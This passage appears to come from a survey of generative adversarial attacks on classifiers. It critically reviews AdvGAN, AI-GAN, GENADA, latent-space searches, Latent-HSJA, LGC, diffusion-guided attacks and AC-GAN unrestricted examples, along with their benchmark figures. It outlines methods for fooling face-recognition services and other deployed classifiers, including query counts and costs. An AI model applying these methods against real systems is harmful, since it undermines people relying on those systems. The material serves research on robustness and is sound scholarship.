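| Target loss, GAN loss and hinge loss | 98.3% |
| Target loss and hinge loss, no discriminator | 91.1% |
| Target loss and a plain penalty on length, similar to Baluja and Fischer's | 86.2% |

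Without the discriminator, failures rose from 1.7% to 8.9%. This is surprising, because a picture needn't look real to fool a classifier, and an extra demand on the generator should make its task harder. The discriminator may have made training more stable, or the settings may have suited the full loss best. With one figure for each version and no repeated runs, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

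Merrigan and Smeaton found no such benefit from a discriminator on undefended images of faces. Their generator, modelled on AdvGAN++, succeeded 98% of the time with or without one, and leaving it out cut the training time per epoch from 20 minutes to 15. When the researchers blurred the images as a simple defence, the generator succeeded 87% of the time with the discriminator and 59% without it.

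The discriminator gave a probability of about 0.5 for every face, altered or not, and Merrigan and Smeaton concluded that it had not learned to detect the alterations. This is plausible, but a discriminator also outputs 0.5 for every input when a GAN reaches its optimum. Some of the altered faces had visible artefacts, which supports their conclusion, but the blurring result suggests that the discriminator did contribute something.

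Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, argue that fooling a discriminator doesn't guarantee fooling a human eye, and that a discriminator is unnecessary if the perturbation is small enough. Their generator, which has no discriminator, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 8.2%, against 20.2% for AdvGAN. Their generator also has a new loss and a component that concentrates the perturbation on the main object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the discriminator.

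When they reran AdvGAN on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of three of the five models did not change. The altered photographs for those three were almost identical to the originals, so the generator had evidently learned to make almost no changes. Too much weight on the GAN loss could cause this, because an unaltered photograph already looks realistic. AdvGAN's high success rates thus depend on a balance between losses that another team may fail to find.

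### First place in the MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues state that their attack came first in a public contest, the *mnist challenge* (2017), "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the share of altered images that the target network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a better attack. Mądry and colleagues, who ran the contest, had trained the network to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. They published its architecture and training code but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them.

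The network therefore misclassified 724 of AdvGAN's 10,000 images, including any it would have misclassified without an attack. That was 78 more than for the runner-up, who had run PGD against three copies of the network that they had trained themselves. The network made 646 errors on the runner-up's images, an accuracy of 93.54%. Xiao and colleagues had no access to the weights for this entry, and their black-box method trains a surrogate on a model's outputs. This was the only test in their paper that outsiders scored, and the attack rarely succeeded.

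White-box access helped only a little. Xiao and colleagues also attacked a second network, which Mądry and colleagues had released in full. AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, the optimisation attack to 91.69% and PGD to 93.66%. The organisers later released the secret network too and opened a white-box leaderboard for it. A single run of PGD left that network with 92.52% accuracy, 50 runs from random starting points left 89.62%, and the best entry by 2021 left 88.00%. The two networks are not identical, but much of AdvGAN's lead over PGD probably arose because Xiao and colleagues tested a weak version of PGD.

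### AI-GAN and the trouble with small margins

An AdvGAN generator can target only one class, so an attacker who wants to target any of 100 classes has to train 100 generators. Bai and colleagues made the target class $t$ an input to the generator and drew it at random during training, so that a single generator can target any class. They also started from an encoder already trained to extract image features.

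The discriminator in AI-GAN has a second output, much like the classifier in AC-GAN, that must name the true class of a perturbed image. During training, a separate attack algorithm supplies further adversarial examples, and learning to classify these correctly makes the second output harder to fool. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_f(t \mid x + G(x,t))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_D(t \mid x + G(x,t))\big] - \mathcal{L}_S.$$

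The first two terms reward the generator when the target model and the discriminator's classifier, respectively, assign the perturbed image to class $t$. $\mathcal{L}_S$ measures how well the discriminator distinguishes real images from perturbed ones. Training the generator against a hardened classifier is meant to make its perturbations stronger.

AI-GAN's average success rates were 99.1% and 98.5% against two MNIST classifiers, and 95.4% and 95.8% against ResNet-32 and Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single generator averaged 87.8%. The CIFAR-100 result is the main advance because it makes targeted attacks practical where there are many classes. Bai and colleagues did not test the new components one at a time, so it is unknown how much the hardened classifier contributed.

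The claim that AI-GAN outperforms AdvGAN is weaker. Bai and colleagues' comparison swaps AdvGAN's published figures, listing 99.3% on ResNet-32 and 94.7% on Wide ResNet. With the figures corrected, AI-GAN is slightly ahead on ResNet-32 and 3.5 points behind on Wide ResNet.

AdvGAN's ranking also depends on which attacks it is compared with. Xiao and colleagues tested it on adversarially trained models, using perturbations generated for the undefended versions. Its success rate fell to between 5.6% and 29.5%, but was still higher than those of FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. They did not include PGD, which did better than AdvGAN in 7 of 12 comparisons when Bai and colleagues added it.

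Chance differences between training runs can be larger than the margins being compared. Zhang and colleagues trained AdvGAN on a ResNet-50 and tried the resulting images on seven other models. When they allowed perturbations about a seventh larger, the average success rate fell from 27.7% to 17.3%. A larger perturbation should help the attacker, so the second generator probably trained badly.

Researchers' tests of their own methods are good evidence that an attack is possible. One generator that fools an undefended classifier on new test images is enough to prove it, and MNIST is large enough for such a test. Other teams have since obtained the same kind of result on faces and photographs. Ranking the methods would require repeated runs and equally careful tuning of every competing method, which few researchers have a reason to do. A success rate on 28-by-28-pixel digits also cannot predict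 the rate on a deployed system, whose inputs are larger and whose owner may have added defences.

### GENADA: the same design on time series

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, applied the design to time series, such as a household's electricity use over a day. The generator has no discriminator and trains against a frozen classifier with two classes. It learns to make the classifier give the wrong one. During training the perturbation is

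$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)),$$

where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The attack itself uses only the sign of each output, so every point in the series moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. If the generator outputs 0.5 for some point and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, that point moves by 0.14 in training and by 0.3 in the attack. The result has the same form as an FGSM perturbation, except that a network has predicted the signs. An iterated version applies the generator several times in smaller steps.

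The table gives the fooling rate, the share of series whose predicted class changes. LSTM, PatchTST and ResCNN are types of classifier. Iterated FGSM takes ten steps.

| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | GENADA, one pass | GENADA, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
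| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The one-pass generator beat iterated FGSM in three of the nine cases. In one of those three, PowerCons with an LSTM, iterated FGSM did much worse than a single FGSM step, which suggests that something was wrong with the iterated attack. Baronov and colleagues report that their generators were the fastest attacks, so GENADA usually gives up some strength for speed.

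Even these figures overstate GENADA's performance, because each is the best result from several generator architectures, whereas FGSM has no architecture to choose. GunPoint has 150 test series, so a rate of 77% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If five equally good generators had independent errors, chance alone would put the best about 4 points above their average.

Baronov and colleagues also offer a theorem on how much the shortcut weakens the attack. If the generator can always get within a distance $\eta$ of the best perturbation, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the theorem limits the reduction in strength to $\frac{L}{2}\eta^2$, plus a term for incomplete training. The proof has a gap, because it uses an upper bound on the loss that the generator reaches where it needs a lower bound. If the loss rises linearly with slope $a$, then $L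 = 0$, and by the proof's reasoning an imprecise generator would be no weaker. Yet a perturbation that stops $\eta$ short of the edge of the budget reaches a loss that is lower by $a\eta$.

Although Baronov and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, training their standard generator requires gradients from the target model. A second version reduces this need by computing iterated FGSM perturbations for the training set once, then training a generator to reproduce them. On Strawberry, which has 613 training series, the best of these generators nearly matched the original attack. On GunPoint, which has only 50, the weaker architectures fell far behind.

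## Laboratory tests of searching a GAN's latent space

AdvGAN and its successors add a perturbation to a real input. An attacker can instead convert the input into a latent vector, shift the vector, and generate a new sample from it. The attacker tries many shifts and keeps the successful sample whose latent vector is nearest to the original one. The generator is an ordinary GAN trained without access to the target model, so it can be used against any classifier of the same kind of data, but the attacker has to run a new search for every input.

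### Converting an input to a latent vector

Zhao and colleagues first trained a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled MNIST digits. They then trained an encoder $I$ to go with the finished generator $G$, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(z, I(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term measures how far a real image is from its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. The second measures how well the encoder recovers a random latent vector from the image generated from it. Without the second term, the encoder might place an unusual digit far from the latent vectors on which the generator trained, where a small shift in the latent space could produce a nonsensical image. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ was the Euclidean distance and $\lambda$ was 1.

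The attack on an image $x$ is then a constrained problem:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x).$$

The adversarial example is $G(z^*)$. Because the condition asks only for a different answer from the classifier $f$, the attacker needs no labelled data. But nothing in it requires the new image to show the same digit. Zhao and colleagues assume that a short shift preserves the digit, and they acknowledge that some of their longer shifts did not. (A class-conditional GAN makes this less likely.)

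### The expanding search

The simplest way to solve the problem has five steps:

1. Encode the image as $z' = I(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random shifts with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$.
3. Add each shift to $z'$, generate the image and query the target model.
4. If no label has changed, raise $r$ by 0.01 and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the successful image with the shortest shift.

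An invented search on a picture of a 5 might go like this:

| Round | Length of shifts | Images with a new label | Shortest successful shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 of 5,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 of 5,000 | none |
| 3 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 3 of 5,000 | 0.023 |

The attack returns the image at distance 0.023 after 15,000 queries, but real searches take far longer. The average distance for LeNet, a small neural network, was 1.61. Searching that far would take about 160 rounds and 800,000 queries for a single digit.

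Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a shrinking search, which starts with a wide radius and works inwards. Suppose the first 5,000 shifts have lengths between 0 and 2, and the shortest successful one is 1.8. The next 5,000 then have lengths between 0 and 1.8. If none of those succeeds, the search concentrates on the outer half, from 0.9 to 1.8, where success is more likely. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search moves inwards in steps of 0.01 until a set number of steps finds nothing new. This was about four times as fast and gave similar results. If it also cut the number of queries fourfold, each digit still took about 200,000 queries.

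Random shifts also overstate the distance to the border. If the border is flat, the expanding search in 64 dimensions would typically first succeed at about twice the true distance.

### Digits, buildings and sentences

The digits that fooled the classifiers had altered pen strokes. For example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The attack also worked on a random forest, a classifier built from decision trees. FGSM and PGD cannot attack a random forest directly because it has no gradient.

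For photographs, Zhao and colleagues used 64-by-64-pixel pictures of churches and towers and a latent vector of 128 numbers. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or replaced a tree with a tower. In the other direction, it replaced a woman standing near the Eiffel Tower with a building. These results are weak evidence of an attack, because a picture that has gained a tower may be correctly labelled "tower", and the classifier chose correctly between the two labels only 71.3% of the time even before the search altered any pictures.

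The text experiments show more clearly what a latent space offers. A sentence has no pixels to change slightly, and swapping words at random usually ruins the grammar. Zhao and colleagues added a network that converts sentences of up to ten words into lists of numbers and back, and searched a latent space of 100 numbers with 100 samples a round. The target models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given that a man in jean shorts is grilling, all three models correctly found a contradiction in "The man is walking his dog." The search then found a different rewording to fool each model:

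| Model | Test accuracy | New sentence | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.0% | "The man is walking by the dog." | Follows |
| LSTM | 69.6% | "The person is walking a dog." | Follows |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | "A man is winning a race." | Neither |

The first two answers are plainly wrong, but the third is defensible because the man winning the race could be somebody else. The most accurate model therefore changed its answer only when the sentence was so different that the right answer was unclear.

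Zhao and colleagues also searched for English sentences that Google Translate, as it stood in October 2017, translated into German with a verb missing. For example, its translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out the eating. They needed only the system's public interface. Because a translator has no class labels, they wrote a small test for the missing verb to use in place of a classifier's output.

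### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

Zhao and colleagues compared classifiers by the average distance at which the search succeeded. Over 100 digits, the average was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and LeNet needed the larger shift for 78 of the digits. A latent vector of 64 standard Gaussian numbers has a typical length of 8, so these shifts are about 16% and 20% of that length. For the three sentence models, the average distances were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26, in order of increasing accuracy. Distance also correlated strongly with accuracy across 80 different digit classifiers, which varied in size, training data and regularisation (measures against overfitting).

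They conclude that the method can evaluate a classifier's accuracy without labelled data. That holds only for classifiers trained in good faith. A program that answers "3" to every picture is about 10% accurate, but it would be infinitely robust by this measure because no shift can change its answer. Latent distance is safer for comparing similar models than for replacing a test set.

### Searching with only the top label

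Sending a commercial service hundreds of thousands of queries per picture would be expensive and easy to notice. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, reduced the number to 20,000 or fewer, still using only the top label. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, adapts an existing pixel attack, HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), to search the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces.

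The attacker has a photograph of person A and wants a face-recognition system to label it as person B. The search starts from a photograph of B, which already has the desired label, and makes it look more and more like A:

1. Encode both photographs and begin at B's latent vector.
2. Move in a straight line towards A's vector, and use a binary search to find the point where the label stops being B.
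3. Query small random changes to the vector at that point and average them, much as in *QEBA*, to estimate which way leads back into B's region.
4. Step that way, then look for a new border point closer to A. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queries run out.

The attack keeps only intermediate pictures that have the label B, so its success rate is 100% by construction. It uses its queries to make the picture look more like A. Na and colleagues compared Latent-HSJA with the pixel version by attacking a ResNet-18 that recognised 307 celebrities with 87.8% accuracy. In the table, higher is better for "face similarity", and lower is better for LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features.

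| Queries | Face similarity, pixels | Face similarity, latent | LPIPS, pixels | LPIPS, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search does much better up to 5,000 queries, but then it almost stops improving and the pixel search overtakes it. Early on, a shift in the latent space changes the whole face coherently, whereas the pixel attack produces a noisy blend of two photographs. Later, the pixel attack can exploit faint patterns that the generator cannot produce. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two, presumably by starting in the latent space and finishing in the pixels.

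They also attacked Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, with the company's permission. The service could recognise more than 10,000 people and charged a tenth of a cent per query, so an attack of about 20,000 queries cost around $20. Over five pairs of celebrities, the average face similarity was 0.694, well below the laboratory figure. An attacker may not need a photograph of person B to start from. When Na and colleagues queried their own classifier with random faces from an earlier StyleGAN, 10,000 queries produced at least one face for 267 of the 307 identities.

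### When the encoder changes the picture

All these attacks begin by encoding a real picture, which the generator rarely reproduces exactly. It may lose skin texture, alter the background or draw a slightly different person. The picture has therefore already changed before the search of the latent space begins.

This error can also inflate the results. Zhao and colleagues' search compares each new label with the label of the original image. If encoding and decoding alone turn a 5 into an image the classifier labels as a 3, the search succeeds in its first round at a distance close to zero, and the encoder's mistake counts as an adversarial example. Na and colleagues avoided this by using only photographs whose label did not change after encoding. However, their similarity scores compare the final picture with the re-encoded photograph of person A. The resemblance to the actual photograph,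 which matters to an attacker, must usually be lower than the scores in the table.

Encoding a picture more exactly can help or hinder an attack. An attacker can adjust the latent vector by gradient descent until the generator reproduces the picture closely. Zhao and colleagues found that refining the encoder's output in this way improved their adversarial examples. Na and colleagues found full optimisation unsuitable because it overfits, producing a vector that reproduces the photograph but no longer gives sensible changes when shifted. They used a trained encoder, pSp, instead. The size of the latent space may explain the difference, since the StyleGAN2 attack describes a face with 9,216 numbers, which leaves far more room to overfit than 64 would.

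Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, removed most of the error with a subtraction. They decode both the original latent vector $z_s$ and the shifted vector $z$, and add only the difference to the real image $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.80, the decoder reproduces it as 0.70, and shifting the latent vector raises this to 0.73. Earlier attacks would use 0.73, which is 0.07 darker than the original even though the shift brightened the pixel. The subtraction gives 0.83, which includes the effect of the shift but not the decoder's error. With no shift, the result is exactly the original photograph.

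Their search, LGC, also uses only the top label. It estimates the direction of the border as Latent-HSJA does, then follows a semicircle in the latent space from the current border point to the original vector. If the border point is 10 units from the original, a point on the semicircle at an angle of $\psi$ from the straight line, measured at the original, is $10\cos\psi$ away, which is 8.7 units at 30° and 5 at 60°. Every point along the curve is therefore closer to the original than the starting point is, and a binary search finds where the curve crosses the border.

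Khine and colleagues tested LGC on 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with the second photograph's label as the target. Against a ResNet-50, LGC's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 12.8 after 10,000 queries, compared with 21.6 for HSJA. Their headline claim of a sixfold reduction is relative to CGBA, another pixel attack, which barely progressed in this test and ended at 77.9. When any wrong label counted as success, pixel attacks sometimes needed smaller perturbations than LGC. Against a vision transformer (ViT), CGBA needed a perturbation of 1.7 and LGC 3.1, although LGC's pictures scored better on perceptual measures.

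On the celebrity classifier, LGC reached an LPIPS of 0.003 after 10,000 queries, against 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. Khine and colleagues attribute the point at which Latent-HSJA stalls to reconstruction error, but this cannot be the direct cause, because Na and colleagues' scores exclude that error. A likelier explanation is that Latent-HSJA is restricted to faces that StyleGAN2 can generate. LGC avoids this restriction by adding its changes to a real photograph. Khine and colleagues also argue that LGC's subtraction doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, since it involves two latent vectors. But one of them, $z_s$, stays fixed throughout an attack, so the search varies only the other.

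In a test without the subtraction, the pictures were blurred and had distorted colours, which is evidence that the subtraction itself matters. Its drawback is that the result is again a real image plus a perturbation, which a defence can try to remove. LGC also uses a plain autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce images) instead of a GAN. One autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for faces and places, whereas Latent-HSJA needs a GAN trained on the right kind of picture.

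### Pretrained autoencoders and diffusion models

Attackers no longer have to train a generator themselves. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator with public weights, contains an autoencoder that compresses photographs of almost anything. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, searched its latent space without sending the target model a single query. They follow the gradient of a surrogate classifier $f_s$ to maximise

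$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(f_s(t(\text{Dec}(z))), y\big)\big] - \lambda \, \text{mean}_i \max\big(0, |\text{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first term is the surrogate's loss on the decoded picture, averaged over random resizings and crops $t$ so that the attack still works however the target model preprocesses its inputs. The second term penalises pixels that change by more than $\varepsilon$, which is set to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The attack runs for 150 steps and smooths the latent shift after every tenth step.

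Shaar and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on nine classifiers, including the surrogate. The average success rate was 89.9% with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, against 83.4% for the best competing attack. It was 92.4% against 90.6% with a ResNet-152, and 98.4% against 79.3% with a VGG-16. The gain was largest when the surrogate and the target belonged to different families of networks. Examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 71.3% of the time, against 49.5% for the best competitor. Shaar and colleagues credit the decoder, which turns latent shifts into smooth, large-scale changes that are more likely than fine noise to affect different networks.

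The comparison is not entirely even, because the penalty is not a hard limit. The altered pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, of 22.3 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels, while an attack that never exceeds 16 levels cannot score below 24 decibels. The encoder causes a good part of the excess. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder without an attack gave 26.0 decibels, a typical change of about 13 levels, and the classifiers got 10.2% of these pictures wrong. Some of those errors may have nothing to do with the encoding, but a baseline like this should be subtracted from any success rate of this kind. The changes were also visible. Eight participants took only 19% of the attacked pictures for originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched ones.

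A full diffusion model lets the attacker intervene while the picture is forming. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, assume that the target model returns its scores. They run the last five of Stable Diffusion's 20 denoising steps backwards to obtain a slightly noisy latent version of the photograph. They then tune one of the model's inputs so that denoising reproduces the photograph as closely as possible, which is their answer to encoder error. The attack shifts the noisy latent once before denoising and again after each of the five steps. In the strongest version, it chooses the direction by estimating a gradient from $q$ random changes $u_k$:

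$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \big[S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)\big]\, u_k,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the leading wrong class and $\eta$ is a small step. If one change raises $S$ by 0.02 and another lowers it by 0.01, the estimate contains the first with twice the weight of the second and with the opposite sign. Six rounds of 60 or 120 queries make 360 or 720 per picture.

The table shows the average accuracy of eleven undefended classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones, and a lower score means the pictures are more natural.

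| Attack | Queries per picture | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| Strongest transfer attack tested (APA-GC) | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Diffusion attack | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Diffusion attack | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Diffusion attack, steered towards the runner-up class | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

This is several hundred times fewer queries than Zhao and colleagues' search needed, on much harder images. Much of the reduction comes from having access to scores instead of only labels. The steered version is the strongest, but its success is harder to interpret because it pushes the diffusion model to add features of the competing class. A picture of a dog may gain so many wolf features that labelling it a wolf is no longer a mistake.

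Chen and colleagues also ran Latent-HSJA in the diffusion model's latent space against a ResNet-50. The network's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, even though the method guarantees success. Its examples lie exactly on the decision boundary, and many reverted to the correct label when the researchers saved them as ordinary image files, which round each pixel to one of 256 levels. More queries bring an example closer to the original picture but don't make it less vulnerable to rounding. An attacker could prevent this by rounding each candidate before querying it, so the result reflects careless evaluation more than a weakness in the method. The diffusion attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries.

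Tuning the reconstruction has not eliminated the encoder's contribution. The weakest of the six versions that Chen and colleagues tried left an average accuracy of 79.6%, so the attack itself had altered the pictures only slightly, yet their signal-to-noise ratio was 24.5 decibels, compared with 23.3 for the strongest version. Measured by squared pixel error, the version that hardly worked therefore changed the pictures about three quarters as much as the successful one, and most of that change probably came from converting the photograph to a latent vector and back.

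## Laboratory tests of GANs whose latent space carries the class

An attacker who generates a picture from random numbers needs no encoder and so avoids its errors, but has no original picture to supply the correct label. Without that label, nobody can tell whether the target model has got the picture wrong, so the attacker has to get the label from the GAN itself. Zhao and colleagues and Na and colleagues started from real pictures, whose labels they could carry over. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, using a generative model to change only chosen attributes of a real face.

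### Three ways to build in the class

AC-GAN, which Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gives the generator a class label $c$ along with the random numbers. Its discriminator also names the class of each picture, through a second output called the auxiliary classifier. Training uses two quantities:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_{\text{fake}})],$$

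$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{fake}})].$$

The discriminator maximises $L_S + L_C$ and the generator maximises $L_C - L_S$. Training therefore opposes the two networks on whether a picture is real, but rewards both when its class is identified correctly. In principle they could learn to represent "3" with a pattern that no person would read as a 3, although too odd a pattern would also make the picture look fake.

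The label on a generated picture is only reliable if the generator reliably produces the class it is given. Odena and colleagues tested their generator with Inception, a separate classifier that chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes. Inception assigned the intended class to 10.1% of the generated pictures and the correct class to 81% of real photographs of the same size. The 10.1% figure doesn't distinguish pictures of the wrong thing from unrecognisable ones, but neither kind is useful as an adversarial example.

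InfoGAN needs no labels. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into ordinary random numbers $z$ and a short code $c$, such as a choice among ten categories. A plain GAN can ignore the code, so they reward the generator for mutual information, which is the amount that seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about $c$. Computing this exactly is hard, so another network, $Q$, guesses the code from the picture and supplies a lower bound:

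$$\min_{G,Q} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q), \qquad L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))] + H(c).$$

$V$ is the ordinary GAN objective. $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the picture, which is $\log 10 = 2.30$ for ten equally likely categories. The bound is 0 if $Q$ always gives the right category a probability of 10%, 2.20 if it always gives 90%, and 2.30 if it always gives 100%.

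On MNIST the bound quickly reached 2.30, so $Q$ could recover the category from the generated digits almost perfectly. The categories also corresponded to digits, though less exactly. When Chen, Duan and colleagues matched each category to a digit and used $Q$ to classify MNIST, it misclassified 5% of the images, including a 7 that it labelled a 9. An attacker who chooses a category can therefore be nearly certain of getting an image from that category, but the image may still show a different digit from the one expected.

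BiGAN adds an encoder $E$ and trains it together with the generator. In the version that Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) describe in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, the discriminator sees pairs, each consisting of a picture and a latent vector:

$$\min_{G,E} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z), z))].$$

Suppose the encoder maps an image of a 7 to the vector $a$, while the generator turns $a$ into a 1. The pair (7, $a$) can then come only from the encoder and the pair (1, $a$) only from the generator, so a perfect discriminator can tell them apart. To fool it, the encoder and generator have to undo each other. Donahue and colleagues proved that they do at the optimum, but found that they do so only approximately in practice.

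The latent vector has been called a "label" that needs no annotation, but it gives a position in the latent space rather than the name of a class. To get the name, an attacker still needs some labelled pictures that show which region belongs to which digit. *Semi-supervised learning with Bidirectional GANs* (2018) treats the usefulness of these vectors for classification as an open question.

| Model | Labels needed for training | What the attacker can set | What the attacker can read off a picture |
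|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | Yes | The class of a new sample | The class, from the auxiliary classifier |
| InfoGAN | No, but someone has to name the categories | The category of a new sample | The category, from $Q$ |
| BiGAN | No | The latent vector | The latent vector, from the encoder |

AC-GAN is the natural choice for making adversarial examples because it lets the attacker choose the class of the generated image, such as the digit 3. It also has a classifier, separate from the model under attack, that can check whether the image belongs to that class. Attackers also use class-conditional GANs to reconstruct training data, as in the PLG-MI method.

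### Searching an AC-GAN

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained an AC-GAN and then searched its latent space for pictures of one class that the target model assigns to another. The attacker picks a source class $y_s$, which the picture should show, and a target class $y_t$, which the target model $f$ should report. Starting from a random latent vector $z^0$ of $m$ numbers, gradient descent adjusts $z$ to minimise

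$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon, 0) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)).$$

The first term falls as the target model assigns a higher probability to the wrong class. The second term keeps $z$ close to its random starting point, because otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier $c$ assigns a higher probability to the source class.

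For example, an attacker may want the target model to classify a picture of a 3 as an 8, using $\lambda_2 = 100$ and keeping $z$ within its allowed range. If the target model gives "8" a probability of 5% and the auxiliary classifier gives "3" a probability of 90%, the total loss is 3.0 + 10.5 = 13.5. A change that raises the first probability to 60% but lowers the second to 80% increases the loss to 0.5 + 22.3 = 22.8. The search avoids this change because the large $\lambda_2$ makes the drop in the second probability outweigh the rise in the first.

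Song and colleagues used that weight for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the target model sorted into men and women. For MNIST they set $\lambda_2$ to zero. The auxiliary classifier had helped to train the MNIST generator, but the search did not use it and relied entirely on the label given to the generator.

The search needs white-box access and took 100 to 500 steps. If it failed, it restarted from a new random vector, so every picture it returned fooled the target model. Song and colleagues also tried a version that adds a small perturbation to the generated picture.

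The tests attacked two kinds of defended model, those with a certified defence and those that had gone through adversarial training. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer. For the certified models, the table's "Perturbation attack" column gives the highest success rate that the proof allows for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. For the adversarially trained models, it gives the success rate that PGD achieved.

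| Target model | Perturbation attack | Search | Search with added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | At most 35.0% | 86.6% | Not tested |
| MNIST, certified (Kolter and Wong) | At most 5.8% | 88.8% | Not tested |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

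The proofs remain valid, because they cover only small changes to existing images and these images are new. The comparison with PGD is uneven, because PGD had to stay within a small budget and the search did not. Still, the table does show that robustness to small perturbations gives little protection against a white-box attacker who can generate new images of digits.

Song and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of data by training their GANs on every available image, including the test sets. The pictures were much less effective against models the search had not used. Other MNIST classifiers still classified 77% to 95% of them correctly, or 63% to 85% with the added perturbation.

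### What the crowd workers saw

Every picture in these tests fooled the target model, so the success rates for the search measure how often people saw the class that the attacker had chosen. Song and colleagues showed each picture to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker chose a label or marked the picture as belonging to no class, and the majority answer counted. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so careless workers cannot explain the failures.

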